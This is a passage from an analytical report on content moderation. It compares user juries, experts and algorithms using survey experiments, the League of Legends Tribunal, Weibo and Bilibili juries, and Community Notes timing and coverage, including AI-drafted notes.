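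The pattern also appears outside Western countries. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. Agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on how legitimate users found a decision. Whether the decision came from an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organization mattered little. A right to contest the decision did not reliably increase its perceived legitimacy. When users could challenge an algorithm's decision but it went against what they wanted, they rated its legitimacy significantly lower. The experiment did not include a jury of users.

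Platforms still have reason to care who decides. If half of users want a post removed and half want it kept, either verdict pleases one half and displeases the other, so the average score stays about the same. On such a post the platform can't raise the average by changing the verdict, so a gain of one or two points from a better process is worth having.

### Forty-five kinds of panel

Martel and colleagues held the outcome constant by telling respondents to suppose that each panel had made a decision they disagreed with. They did this because they considered an institution legitimate if people accept its right to decide even when they dislike its decisions.

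YouGov surveyed 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. Each respondent rated 20 imaginary panels that would decide whether to label online content "harmfully misleading" on a platform such as Facebook. Lay juries came from the national population, the platform's users or a politically balanced pool. They had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either discussed the content or judged it separately. In some juries, the members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Expert panels always had three members, who were fact-checkers, journalists or specialists in the relevant field, such as health professionals for medical claims. The 45 possible options also included an algorithm, the head of the company and a coin flip for comparison.

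Respondents rated the same five qualities as in the earlier study, this time on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral, and the researchers averaged the answers. In the table, the lay juries of three took no test and had no discussion. The experts did not discuss the content unless noted.

| Decision-maker | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, with discussion | 4.33 |
| Nationally representative jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.21 |
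| Domain experts | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of 3 | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury of 3 | 3.45 |
| Jury of 3 platform users | 3.15 |
| Algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

A basic jury of platform users scored only slightly better than the algorithm. A nationally representative jury scored much higher, by about 0.77 points, when it had 30 members, a knowledge test and discussion, which brought it level with domain experts who did not confer. Increasing its size from 30 to 3,000 did not raise the score further.

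Whether the best lay juries equaled the best experts depends on the measure. Respondents rated domain experts who discussed the content about 0.12 points higher than the best lay jury. But when respondents had to choose between two panels, they picked the best representative jury 67.6 percent of the time it appeared, the best balanced jury 67.0 percent, and those experts 66.1 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

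Discussion raised the rating of domain experts by 0.16, and most other panels gained a similar amount. A politically balanced jury of three gained almost nothing, perhaps because respondents expected a Democrat and a Republican to argue without persuading each other. Respondents were rating the idea of discussion, and the evidence on whether discussion improves verdicts is mixed. A platform could therefore make a jury look more legitimate by adding a discussion that made its decisions no better, or even worse.

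The absolute ratings are modest. People who disagreed with the best lay jury were roughly neutral about its right to decide, with a rating of 4.21. That may be a reasonable amount of acceptance to expect from them.

### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but they still rated a basic expert panel above a basic lay jury. Martel and colleagues therefore doubt that Meta's decision to end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States reflected the preferences of even its right-leaning users.

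Republicans rated the best version of the lay jury (30 people, with a test and discussion) significantly higher than the best version of the expert panel (experts who conferred). Democrats rated the experts significantly higher, and independents rated the two almost equally (4.01 and 3.98). The near tie in the whole sample comes partly from averaging these opposite preferences. A platform that chose either would disappoint one party, though less than if it chose three ordinary users.

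These party comparisons average the three kinds of expert, including the less popular journalists. Lay juries' lead among Republicans might be smaller against domain experts alone.

Republicans did value knowledge. The test raised their ratings of lay juries in general, although the researchers found no clear effect on politically balanced ones. They conclude that Republicans' doubts are probably about who the experts are, not expertise itself. This gives some support to a mixed design, such as a lay jury briefed by an expert, though neither survey tried one.

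### How far jury design reconciles the two studies

Respondents rated experts above the jury in the first survey, but rated the best juries as highly as experts in the second. These results hardly conflict, because Pan and colleagues tested only a jury of Facebook users, and users were the lay jurors that Martel and colleagues' respondents liked least.

The size of the gaps fits this explanation. Respondents rated experts above the jury by about 8 percent of the scale's range in the first survey, and above the basic jury of three users by about 17 percent in the second. The first survey's jury had six members who received training and discussed the case, and the second survey suggests that such features help. The comparison is rough, since the first estimate has a wide margin of error and the two surveys described their experts differently. But the difference between the gaps could have arisen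 without any change in public opinion.

The best-rated jury differs in important ways from the one that supporters of user juries proposed. Supporters want users to judge because users live under the rules, but respondents preferred people drawn from the whole country. A knowledge test also works against random selection. If people with less education fail it more often, the jury will no longer be representative unless the platform recruits extra members from the groups that fail more. It is also hard for thirty people to hold one conversation. Respondents were only reading a description, so they did not have to think about these problems.

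The second survey also did not offer paid contractors as an option, though they do much of the reviewing now. Respondents preferred a jury to a coin flip or Mark Zuckerberg, but the survey did not test whether they would prefer one to contractors. The only evidence on that question is the first survey's inconclusive comparison.

### A well-liked process can still be unfair

Surveys can measure a jury's perceived legitimacy, which is whether people think it has rightful authority. Whether it actually has that authority is a moral question about whether it ought to be able to decide and whether others ought to go along with it. The answer might depend on users' consent, a fair hearing, respect for rights or the quality of the decisions. A court can have rightful authority to protect a hated speaker even when most people think it doesn't.

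An average rating can also hide a minority's objections. Suppose 90 percent of users rate a process at 4.5 and the other 10 percent, whom it regularly fails, rate it at 2. The average is 4.25, which would be higher than the rating of the best lay jury in the survey. Pan and colleagues had about three Black participants, so their results could not have shown such a pattern. Martel and colleagues had a large enough sample to look at some minorities, but they report only a comparison between political parties.

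A simulation in *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) gives some reason to think the problem is real. It used data from 16,221 Americans, who rated the toxicity of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and said whether each comment they rated should come down. Chen and Lee drew simulated teams of 20 moderators from these people, let one randomly chosen member who had rated a comment decide whether it stayed, and repeated this 2,000 times for each kind of team. They then calculated how much the toxicity of the remaining comments had fallen according to each group's own ratings.

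Some of the teams matched the US population and others matched the makeup of people who actually moderate. In every case, perceived toxicity fell less for lesbian, gay and bisexual users (9.3 to 11.4 percent) than for everyone else (14 to 18 percent). Black users had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups (10.6 to 13.5 percent), even though Black respondents were more likely than white ones to want the same comment removed. Other moderators often left up the comments that Black users found most toxic.

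In Chen and Lee's study, LGB users caught up with others only when they made up more than about 40 percent of the pool. When five moderators decided by majority vote, which is closer to a small jury, LGB users had to make up about 70 percent of the pool to catch up, and Black users about 60 percent. The best-rated lay design in the other survey was a nationally representative jury, but Chen and Lee's results imply that both groups would still lag behind others under national representation.

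The simulation included no discussion, so a minority member had no chance to explain a coded insult. The majority votes also relied on a model to predict how people would have judged comments they had not rated. The measure treats each group's perceptions as accurate, but an unequal reduction isn't always unfair. If one group regards ordinary criticism of its beliefs as toxic, leaving the criticism up may be right. Still, the groups that fared worst are often targets of online abuse, and calling them simply oversensitive would need some argument.

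Moderation can also wrongly remove minorities' posts, as Haimson and colleagues found for Black and transgender users. A process can both wrongly remove a group's posts and leave up the abuse its members report without becoming much less popular.

Perceived legitimacy still matters. A platform needs users to follow its decisions, and under theories that base authority on consent, widespread rejection of a process is itself an objection to it. But a platform that uses surveys to choose its judges should report the ratings given by the groups that stand to lose most, and should check separately how the decisions affect those groups.

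### The losing side, over time

Neither survey asked the people affected by the verdict. Respondents were bystanders, who had little at stake in a decision about a stranger's post. An author whose post disappears, or a person who reported a slur that stays up, may care more about the result or about having had a chance to explain. Pan and colleagues chose bystanders deliberately, since most users never take part in a moderation dispute and an institution needs broad support. This is a good reason to study bystanders, but it leaves open whether the people affected accept the verdicts.

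The content used in these studies also favors experts. Martel and colleagues asked only about misleading content, where specialist knowledge is relevant. The earlier survey included hate speech and incitement to violence, but with only three posts of each kind, and neither study covered harassment. It is not obvious who would count as a domain expert on the "greedy pig" comment between friends, and people might prefer a jury there.

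Both surveys covered only Americans, and their findings about algorithms may be out of date, because in 2023 few people would have pictured a system that could read a thread and explain its decision. Martel and colleagues mention a study in which people came to trust AI much more after talking with it about a conspiracy theory they believed.

The largest gap is evidence on how acceptance changes over time. Courts can build up goodwill that helps them keep public support after unpopular decisions. Pan and colleagues give the example of *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. Compliance was swift, and the US Supreme Court's standing did not measurably fall. A platform jury starts with no such goodwill, and respondents can't develop any when they see each decision-maker once in a 15-minute survey. Over a year, users might get used to juries and accept defeats that would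 annoy them today, or they might see two juries treat similar posts differently and lose whatever trust they had.

A platform could test whether people accept jury verdicts by randomly assigning disputed posts to juries or paid reviewers and tracking the people who lost. It could record whether they appealed, broke the same rule again or left the platform, and ask them a year later whether the jury had any right to decide.

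## What happened when platforms gave cases to their users

Three companies have let users judge one another for years at a time. Riot Games, an American game developer, did so from 2011 to 2014. The Chinese microblogging site Weibo set up user juries in 2012, and the Chinese video site Bilibili did the same in 2017. None of them randomly split cases between juries and paid reviewers, so we can't tell from their records which group decides better. But the verdicts had real consequences, and some volunteers judged more than a thousand cases, far more than anyone did in the experiments.

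### How the League of Legends Tribunal worked

In Riot's game League of Legends, two teams of five play against each other for 20 to 50 minutes. Most teammates are strangers, and a player who blames them for a defeat may insult them or start losing on purpose. Riot opened the Tribunal in May 2011 so that other players could judge this behavior.

After a match, any player could report another under one of ten headings. A player became a case after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches (Blackburn and Kwak, *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, 2014). Riot picked up to five of the reported matches at random. For each match, judges saw the chat log, the scoreboard and the reporters' comments, without the players' names. Riot left out reports of poor play, refusing to communicate and quitting the match. The file also lacked the chats from before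 and after each match. In *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014), one player said he had been abusive in those chats because he thought no one could see it.

Only experienced players could judge. PC Gamer's *Riot Games hopes tribunal system will clean up League of Legends community* lists level 30, the highest level, as the requirement at launch, while Kou and Nardi give level 20, so Riot may have lowered it. Judges could take up to 20 cases a day and had to spend a minimum amount of time on each. They voted to punish or pardon, or skipped the case, and the majority vote decided the outcome. Punishments ranged from a one-day suspension to a permanent ban.

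Riot never disclosed how many people voted on each case. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) puts the number at 100 to 150. Blackburn and Kwak divide Riot's total of 105 million votes by an estimated 560,000 accused players and get about 190. Dividing the same total by the 1.46 million cases they collected would give only about 70. By any of these estimates, the Tribunal was closer to a large crowd rating than to a courtroom jury.

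Judges could not discuss cases inside the system, so they argued on Riot's forum. Riot's vague rules (one asked players to show "Grace in Defeat") gave them a lot to argue about. One new judge asked why anyone had reported a player whose only message was "gg noobs" ("good game, beginners"), and others explained that it was an insult to the losing side. Besides voting on individual cases, players wrote and revised guides that defined offenses such as offensive language, and Riot put the guides at the top of the forum. A Tribunal designer told Kou and Nardi that Riot wanted to learn from the votes what behavior players found acceptable.

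Riot's staff kept final authority over Tribunal cases. MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* reported at launch that customer support staff would audit the system for accuracy and fairness. Staff also answered complaints on the forum. In one case, a suspended player protested that he had always tried his best, and Riot's director of player experience reviewed his history and permanently closed his account. In another, the director asked forum users to review a verdict with the punished player's consent, and 5,813 of 6,961 voters favored punishment.

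### How predictable the verdicts were

In April 2013, Blackburn and Kwak collected the 1.46 million cases from servers in North America, western Europe and South Korea, along with 10.9 million player reports. They turned each case into 534 numbers, such as how often the accused died in the game, how many teammates reported him and how pleasant the words in his messages were. They then trained a program to learn which numbers were associated with punishment.

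Using game statistics, reports and chat together, the program had an AUC of 0.80. Any one of the three alone gave about 0.72. Training worked best on cases in which an overwhelming majority of judges had agreed. The program recognized overwhelming pardons well (0.88) and overwhelming punishments less well (0.75). The best single predictor was the tone of the accused's messages.

The program could only count words and events, so a score of 0.80 suggests that many verdicts followed fairly obvious features of the case. The rest of the variation may exist because judges understood context that the program missed, or because close verdicts depended on who happened to vote.

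Riot designer Jeffrey Lin said in 2013 that the judges and Riot's in-house team agreed on about 80 percent of cases. Blackburn and Kwak compare this figure with their program's score and suggest that software could replace the judges with no real loss of accuracy. But the program's score measures how well it predicted the judges' decisions, not the staff's. If it matched the judges on 80 percent of cases, and its mistakes were unrelated to the judges' disagreements with the staff, it would match the staff on only 68 percent.

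Even Lin's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges voted to punish. A player's analysis quoted by Kou and Nardi implies that about two-thirds of cases ended in punishment. A Reddit user's count, reported in KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon*, implies that more than 90 percent did. If judges and staff each punished two-thirds of the accused, they would agree on 56 percent of cases by chance, so 80 percent agreement would be respectable (a kappa of about 0.55). If each punished 90 percent, they would agree on 82 percent of cases by chance, so 80 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

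Riot also claimed that the Tribunal reformed players. Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends Reveals Tribunal Statistics to Punish or Pardon Reported Players* (2011) reports that half of those punished improved, and by May 2012 Riot put the figure at 74 percent. Neither figure has a comparison group. Players who collect hundreds of reports are probably at their worst when their case opens, and some would have improved without being punished.

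### Why Riot closed it

Riot took the Tribunal offline in spring 2014. According to *League of Legends Tribunal Probably Isn't Coming Back Soon*, Riot described this as temporary maintenance while it worked on punishing players faster. In Kotaku's *League Of Legends Is Bringing Back An Old System To Deal With Jerks* (2015), Lin said that judges saw only bad behavior, which biased them towards punishing. He also said that verdicts came too late for players to understand what they had done wrong, and that the system worked only in English.

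Some of this conflicts with other evidence. Lin had called Riot's own staff less lenient than the judges, so if the judges were biased towards punishment, the staff were more so. And Blackburn and Kwak collected 220,614 cases from the Korean server, where most of the chat was in Korean. Slowness is the most convincing reason, because nobody voted on a case until hundreds of reports had come in.

Software took over the Tribunal's work. Nine months later, PCGamesN's *League of Legends player behaviour at record bests despite missing Tribunal* reported that, by Riot's figures, racism, homophobia, sexism and death threats appeared in only about 2 percent of matches. Lin promised a new Tribunal that would also reward good behavior, but a colleague later said it was probably not coming back any time soon.

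Some players wanted the Tribunal back after Riot replaced it with automated moderation. Kou and Gui's *When Code Governs Community* compared forum threads from before and after the change. Of 161 threads from the Tribunal's time, 24 questioned its legitimacy or reliability. Of 159 threads from the automated period, 117 asked Riot to let players judge again, often arguing that software could not understand the context of a remark. Kou and Gui found the threads by searching for "Tribunal", which after 2014 would mostly turn up people who wanted it back. So the numbers don't show what most players thought, but they suggest that at least some active users still valued judging their peers after three years of doing it.

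### Weibo's juries

Weibo modeled its system on courts. In May 2012 it published a community convention and invited users to help enforce it. Zhao and Hu (2025) collected eleven million public cases from 2012 to 2021 for *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, though they can't be sure that Weibo published every case.

Weibo required jurors to be at least 18, with a verified identity, an account more than 180 days old, more than 100 posts and more than 50 followers. It accepted people in the order they applied. When someone reported a post, Weibo could decide the case itself, dismiss it, ignore it or send it to a jury of several jurors drawn at random. The reported user could post a defense, and each juror had 24 hours to vote alone on whether the post broke the rules and explain why in writing. Anyone could read the arguments,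 votes and reasons. Weibo promised to follow the verdict but set the penalty itself, and Zhao and Hu found no clear relation between the vote margin and the severity of the penalty.

Weibo's juries decided about 258,600 cases, or 2.3 percent of the total (11.9 percent while the system was fully active, from 2012 to 2014). In the first year, these cases mainly concerned plagiarism. From late 2013, Weibo sent juries far more quarrels between users, and by the end verbal abuse made up 65 percent of their cases and harassment 33 percent. Misinformation and appeals went to separate juries of verified experts, but juries decided only 315 misinformation cases.

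The reported user won 2.7 percent of the verbal abuse cases that juries decided and 0.2 percent of those that Weibo decided itself. For harassment, the figures were 7.4 and 2.8 percent. Jurors may have been more lenient, but they also saw different cases from Weibo's staff. In Zhao and Hu's statistical model, which adjusts for the type of case, juries favored the reporting side more than Weibo did. The model apparently treats Weibo's dismissal of a report as a loss for the reporter, which would explain why its result conflicts with the percentages above.

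The juries stopped in 2014. Zhao and Hu don't know why, but they point out that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was gaining power at the time. Weibo revived the juries in 2021 with hundreds of members per case. The new rules require jurors to accept Weibo's "unified management and instructions", and the experts now only advise. Most new cases do not appear on the original public site.

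### Bilibili's Disciplinary Committee

On Bilibili, viewers' comments scroll across the video. The company employs 3,800 people to check content, but its software handles slang from games and animation poorly, and the volume of comments is enormous. In *Shifting platform governance*, Shang (2025) describes how the company created a committee of users to judge comments. Shang took part in the committee for eight months between 2020 and 2023.

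Members need a verified identity, a clean record and a history of activity on the site. Their training comes mostly from Bilibili's ordinary entrance exam, which covers the rules and comment etiquette, and from weekly reports on typical cases. A term lasts one month, and members who want to stay must be active on at least 10 days and judge at least 50 cases. In return, they get a badge called "force for justice" and free virtual coins.

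About 300 members vote on each Bilibili case, and the majority decides. They can watch the video first and read one another's comments. They can also see one another's votes, so early votes may sway members who look before voting. A member who disagrees with a result can appeal by email, and Bilibili occasionally changes the outcome of a controversial case. The company also uses the cases to improve its detection software, so members are labeling data as well as judging comments.

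In the 242 cases Shang judged, an average of only about 26 percent of jurors usually watched that kind of video. Because the site was so varied, most jurors were outsiders to the videos they judged and probably lacked the local knowledge that supporters of juries value in peers. These figures come from one member's cases and may not be typical.

Shang names Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and the delivery app Meituan among the platforms that have adopted similar juries.

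| | League of Legends Tribunal | Weibo juries | Bilibili Disciplinary Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2011 to 2014 | 2012 to 2014, revived in 2021 | since 2017 |
| Volume | 105 million votes by March 2013 | about 258,600 verdicts by the end of 2021 | no published total; at least 50 cases per member per month |
| Jury size | undisclosed; estimates run from about 70 to 190 | several, then hundreds after 2021 | about 300 |
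| Incentive | game currency for voting with the majority, later only scores and rankings | no substantial reward | badge and virtual coins |
| Binding? | yes, unless staff stepped in | Weibo promised to follow verdicts but set the penalty | yes, but Bilibili can change results |
| Staff review | audits and individual reviews | Weibo chose the cases; expert jurors heard appeals | appeals by email |
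| Fate | Riot replaced it with software | suspended, then revived with less power | still running when Shang last took part, in 2023 |

### Tired jurors and heavy users

Laboratory jurors serve for an hour or two, so experiments can't show whether they would still read carefully after a year. Zhao and Hu measured this on Weibo by scoring the rarity of each reason jurors wrote. "Decide.", which appears more than 1.2 million times, scored 2.12 bits, while a reason that only one juror ever wrote scored 22.14.

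The average score fell over time in every monthly cohort of jurors, and later cohorts started with lower scores. In 2013, more and more jurors typed a space or a punctuation mark instead of a reason. Over the same period, the reporting side won more often, until it was winning nearly every case.

The obvious explanation is that jurors got tired and approved reports they had barely read. Zhao and Hu blame a lack of incentives. But Weibo was also replacing plagiarism disputes with insult cases, and a plain insult needs little explanation, so some of the decline may reflect easier cases. Most users who lost a case in the later period got no useful reason, although giving reasons was supposed to be one of the advantages of a jury.

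A small group also cast most of the votes. By the end of 2021, 76,131 people had served on Weibo's juries. The median juror voted nine times and the most active about 1,300 times. Zhao and Hu's scores imply that jurors gave between 4.6 and 5.2 million reasons. If each vote came with one reason, the average juror voted more than 60 times, and the less active half of jurors cast at most about 7 percent of the votes. Drawing jurors at random from the pool doesn't prevent this if some people answer every summons and others ignore them.

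Respondents in surveys of perceived legitimacy evaluate a jury drawn from the whole population, but most verdicts on Weibo came from people who liked judging, or at least kept doing it. Bilibili's quota of 50 cases a month presumably excludes casual members, which may keep the quality of voting up but makes the remaining jurors even less representative. Riot's limit of 20 cases a day at least restricted how many verdicts one enthusiast could influence.

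Tribunal judges cast 47 million votes in the first year and another 58 million in roughly the next ten months, so total volume did not fall. But the game was growing, and newcomers may have replaced individual judges who tired as Weibo's did.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive. Kou and Nardi interviewed 37 players, 11 of whom had judged cases. One who judged the maximum every day said, "I like doing my part for the League community." *Managing disruptive behavior through non-hierarchical governance* (2017), based on interviews with participants from both League of Legends and Weibo, also found that they were passionate about taking part, but that they struggled with the system and went beyond the role it gave them. People who agree to an interview about judging are likely to be keen, so these studies provide little evidence about the volunteers who left.

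### Rewards for voting with the majority

At first Riot paid judges five Influence Points, worth about two cents, for each vote that matched the majority. It later dropped the payments but continued to score judges. According to Kou and Gui, Riot counted a vote as "correct" if it agreed with the majority, and ranked judges by how many cases they reviewed and how often they were correct. Riot then added a public ladder for the top 1,000 judges, as Surrender at 20 reported in *New Tribunal Features* (2012).

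A reward like this costs little and needs no staff to check the votes, but it encourages people to predict one another's votes. Suppose a judge thinks that a player deserves a pardon but sees a 75 percent chance that the majority will punish him. Voting to punish would earn the reward three times as often as an honest vote to pardon. If two-thirds of all cases end in punishment, a judge who always votes to punish without reading the files is counted as correct two-thirds of the time.

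Judges also kept a streak of correct votes, and skipping a case did not break it. This gave anyone protecting a streak a good reason to skip borderline cases, where a careful, undecided judge is most useful, and leave them to people who were more confident or cared less about their score.

Riot tried to protect the quality of votes by letting judges skip difficult cases and requiring them to spend a minimum time on each one. It is unclear how much the rewards distorted the votes. The judges were more lenient than Riot's staff, so they don't seem to have rushed to punish players, but nobody has compared votes from before and after the rewards ended. Community Notes has a related problem, because contributors gain standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status.

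A platform could avoid this by scoring judges on a few clear-cut cases that staff have already decided, mixed in with the real ones. That would catch people who don't read the files and leave judges free to disagree on borderline cases. It would also give staff more influence over who remains a judge.

### Who chooses the cases

The companies wrote the rules and chose which cases users saw. At Weibo, juries received 2.3 percent of cases with one reporter, 18.7 percent of those with three and 37.8 percent of those with more than three, not counting the cases that Weibo ignored.

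Few of these cases were hard. Only 5.8 percent were close, with the two sides separated by no more than a fifth of the votes. About a third were unanimous, and the reported user won only 101 of those. Weibo used juries mostly where the answer was clear and many people were watching, whereas supporters of juries want them for borderline cases. Zhao and Hu suspect that the company wanted the votes as public backing for verdicts that might otherwise cause resentment. Juries did little to reduce the workload of Weibo's staff.

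Users also tried to influence the system. Zhao and Hu found 227 clusters of people, including fans of rival singers, who had repeatedly reported the same accounts. But the clusters accounted for only about 14,000 of eleven million cases, so organized reporting was a small problem compared with the company's control over what reached a jury.

State control is harder to measure because it mostly happens before a jury meets. Zhao and Hu believe that censors removed politically sensitive posts before anyone could report them. Weibo also rejected a growing share of misinformation reports, often on vague grounds, which Zhao and Hu attribute to the political risk of checking claims about public affairs. Of Shang's 242 cases, 198 concerned entertainment or daily life, and none was politically sensitive. Shang lists Chinese regulation, Bilibili's own screening of videos and the site's playful character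 as likely reasons. Jurors in such a system have a real say over insults and spoilers, but not over political disputes, where an independent verdict would matter most.

Some of this happened outside China too. Riot decided which reports reached judges and what evidence they saw, and it closed the Tribunal without asking the judges. But in China a regulator also oversaw the company, and jurors who objected had even less chance of changing the rules.

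Publication gave some protection, because outsiders could count the cases Weibo had kept from juries. Nobody could do this for the Tribunal's audits, which were unpublished. A stronger protection would be to draw jury cases at random from all disputed ones and have an outside body check the draw. Bilibili picks some cases at random, but only from trending videos that have already passed its own review.

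## Speed, coverage and cost

Any system of lay judgment has to settle how long to wait for a verdict, how many items to cover and how much to spend. The Tribunal opened a case only after hundreds of reports, and Weibo's juries decided 2.3 percent of cases. Using more raters and requiring more agreement makes verdicts more stable, but it also delays them and reduces their number.

Suppose a platform can collect 10,000 ratings a day on proposed notes, and that 70 percent of users would approve of a good note and 40 percent of a poor one. The table shows what three rules would do if the platform drew raters at random.

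| Rule for showing a note | Good notes shown | Poor notes shown | Notes judged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 raters approve | 85% | 17% | 1,000 |
| 8 of 10 raters approve | 38% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 30 of 50 raters approve | 95% | 0.3% | 200 |

Requiring eight approvals out of ten instead of six keeps out nearly all the poor notes, but it also rejects more than half of the good ones. Asking 50 people about each note solves both problems, but the same number of ratings then covers only a fifth as many notes. Each decision also takes longer. If a note attracts five ratings an hour, ten ratings take two hours and 50 take ten hours.

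Community Notes also requires approval from both camps, so a note can have plenty of ratings and still be waiting for the right ones.

### How long a note takes to appear

Most published average times for Community Notes fall between 15 and 26 hours. They differ because researchers start timing at different moments and study different posts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to time notes from January 2023 to May 2025. Mohammadi and colleagues cover the four years to January 2025 and cite two other averages. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median from a study led by Yuwei Chuai. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers only health posts.

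| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | post goes up | first helpful note | mean 65.7, median 15.3 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | contributor writes the note | note becomes helpful | mean 21.7, median 6.2 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | apparently when a contributor writes the note | note appears | mean 26 |
| Two studies cited by Mohammadi and colleagues | apparently when the post goes up | note appears | means 15 and 24.3 |
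| Chuai's study, cited by Arora and colleagues | post goes up | note appears | median 18.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | health post goes up | first verdict, helpful or not | 17.6 (two medians added together) |

The means are much higher than the medians because some notes arrive days late. The figures for helpful notes also leave out posts that never got one, including most posts with a proposed note.

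Much of the delay comes before anyone votes. On health posts, the median wait for the first note was 10.4 hours, and the first verdict took another 7.2 hours. Even with instant voting, a typical health post would go uncorrected for about ten hours.

Most of a post's spread typically happens before its note appears. Arora and colleagues cite a study that found a post gets half of its reposts within 6.25 hours on average. Mohammadi and colleagues report from the same line of research that only 13.5 percent of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life. They also cite Renault and colleagues, who found that a post has typically reached 80 percent of its audience by the time its note appears. Renault's team found that a note cuts reposts by nearly half. If it also halves the remaining audience, it reduces the total audience by only about a tenth.

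A platform could show notes sooner by requiring fewer ratings, but many early decisions to show a note don't last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2 percent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. So some readers saw a correction that contributors no longer supported a few days later, and later readers didn't see it at all. X limits this by locking a note's status after two weeks.

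### How many posts get a note

Mohammadi and colleagues found that 13.55 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever showed one. They cite research by De and colleagues in which 91 percent of such posts had no note that reached helpful status. Counts by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues from July 2025 imply that 10.5 percent of posts with a proposed note showed one.

Other figures describe notes instead of posts. Wu and colleagues found that 87.9 percent of health notes never left "needs more ratings", and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues put the share for all notes at 88.5 percent. A post can have several notes and needs only one to succeed, so these percentages can't be used as the share of posts left without a note. Having many proposed notes doesn't guarantee that one will appear. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 proposed notes, more than any other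 post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, and none appeared.

A missing note is not always a failure, because some proposed notes are bad, and on roughly two-thirds of noted posts at least one contributor said that no note was needed. But the percentages also leave out misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users asked for notes on 2.4 million posts between July 2024 and May 2025, nearly twice the number of posts that had ever received a proposed note by July 2025. Many of those requests may have been frivolous, but they suggest that contributors leave many posts untouched.

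A shortage of raters explains part of the problem. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, a note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status. In June 2026, 54 percent of unresolved notes had fewer than ten. The other 46 percent had enough ratings but not enough agreement, so more raters would not necessarily have helped.

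David Rand, who worked on the experiment with Facebook's articles, foresaw the shortage of raters. In MIT News' *Study*, he calls rating a public goods problem, because everyone benefits when someone identifies misinformation but no individual has much reason to do it. He was more worried that nobody would take part than that zealots would take over.

### Requests for notes

X began letting users request notes on posts in July 2024. When Chuai and colleagues collected their data, a post needed five requests before X alerted its top writers, and only 6.3 percent of posts with a request got that many.

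Of the 98,685 English-language posts for which notes were requested, 53.6 percent received a proposed note, but contributors would have written most of those notes anyway. Chuai and colleagues estimate that requests prompted notes on about 12 percent of posts, but they describe this figure once as a share of all requested posts and once as a share of those that received a proposed note. If the second description is right, requests prompted notes on about 6.5 percent of requested posts.

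Notes prompted by requests were more helpful and less polarized than other notes, partly because top writers picked the most misleading posts. Political posts were less likely than other requested posts to receive a note. Requests therefore direct some effort to posts where notes are useful, but they don't supply more raters, and waiting for several people to request a note takes time.

### Notes drafted by AI

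X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. R Street counted 7.4 percent of notes as AI-written in the period to March 2026. By June, X's own Community Writer program was producing 41 percent of proposed notes, according to Miller and colleagues.

The program takes posts from feeds that X compiles from requests and other signs of doubt, such as users asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research each post and draft notes, and other models discard weak drafts. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Human contributors decide which of the remaining notes appear.

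The Community Writer uses raters' time well. In June 2026, it produced 52 percent of helpful notes while receiving 22 percent of ratings. About 29 percent of the ratings it received went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17 percent for the best human writers. Miller and colleagues also report that the daily number of helpful notes, from people and AI together, rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

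Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, but their figures suggest that AI notes replaced some human ones. The total number of helpful notes rose to 1.86 times its old level. If AI wrote at least 52 percent of them, people wrote at most 48 percent, or about 0.89 times as many as before. This estimate is rough because it applies June's share to September's total. They also point out that 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes. We can't tell how many of those posts would otherwise have gone without a helpful note, because some contributors may have seen a good AI note and decided not to write their own.

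The success rate per post remains low. By the team's counts, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in four weeks, and about 9 percent of those posts got a helpful note. Coverage increased because there were many more attempts, not because agreement was easier to reach.

Any gain in coverage may also come mostly from easier posts. The model that selects posts discards 83 percent of the largest feed, including about a quarter of the posts in that feed where a human-written note succeeded. Tuning a program to produce helpful notes will tend to steer it away from posts that divide the two camps. Coverage could then rise overall while the most polarizing posts stay uncorrected.

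The effect on speed is harder to judge. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the program was first 60 percent of the time, not counting notes it deleted. But the median post was three hours old when it entered the largest feed and ten hours old when it entered the smallest. Miller and colleagues also cite a field test by Li and Bakker, in which an AI writer's notes earned better ratings than human ones but took longer to arrive. Even an early draft has to wait for raters, and Arora and colleagues argue that evaluation is now the main bottleneck.

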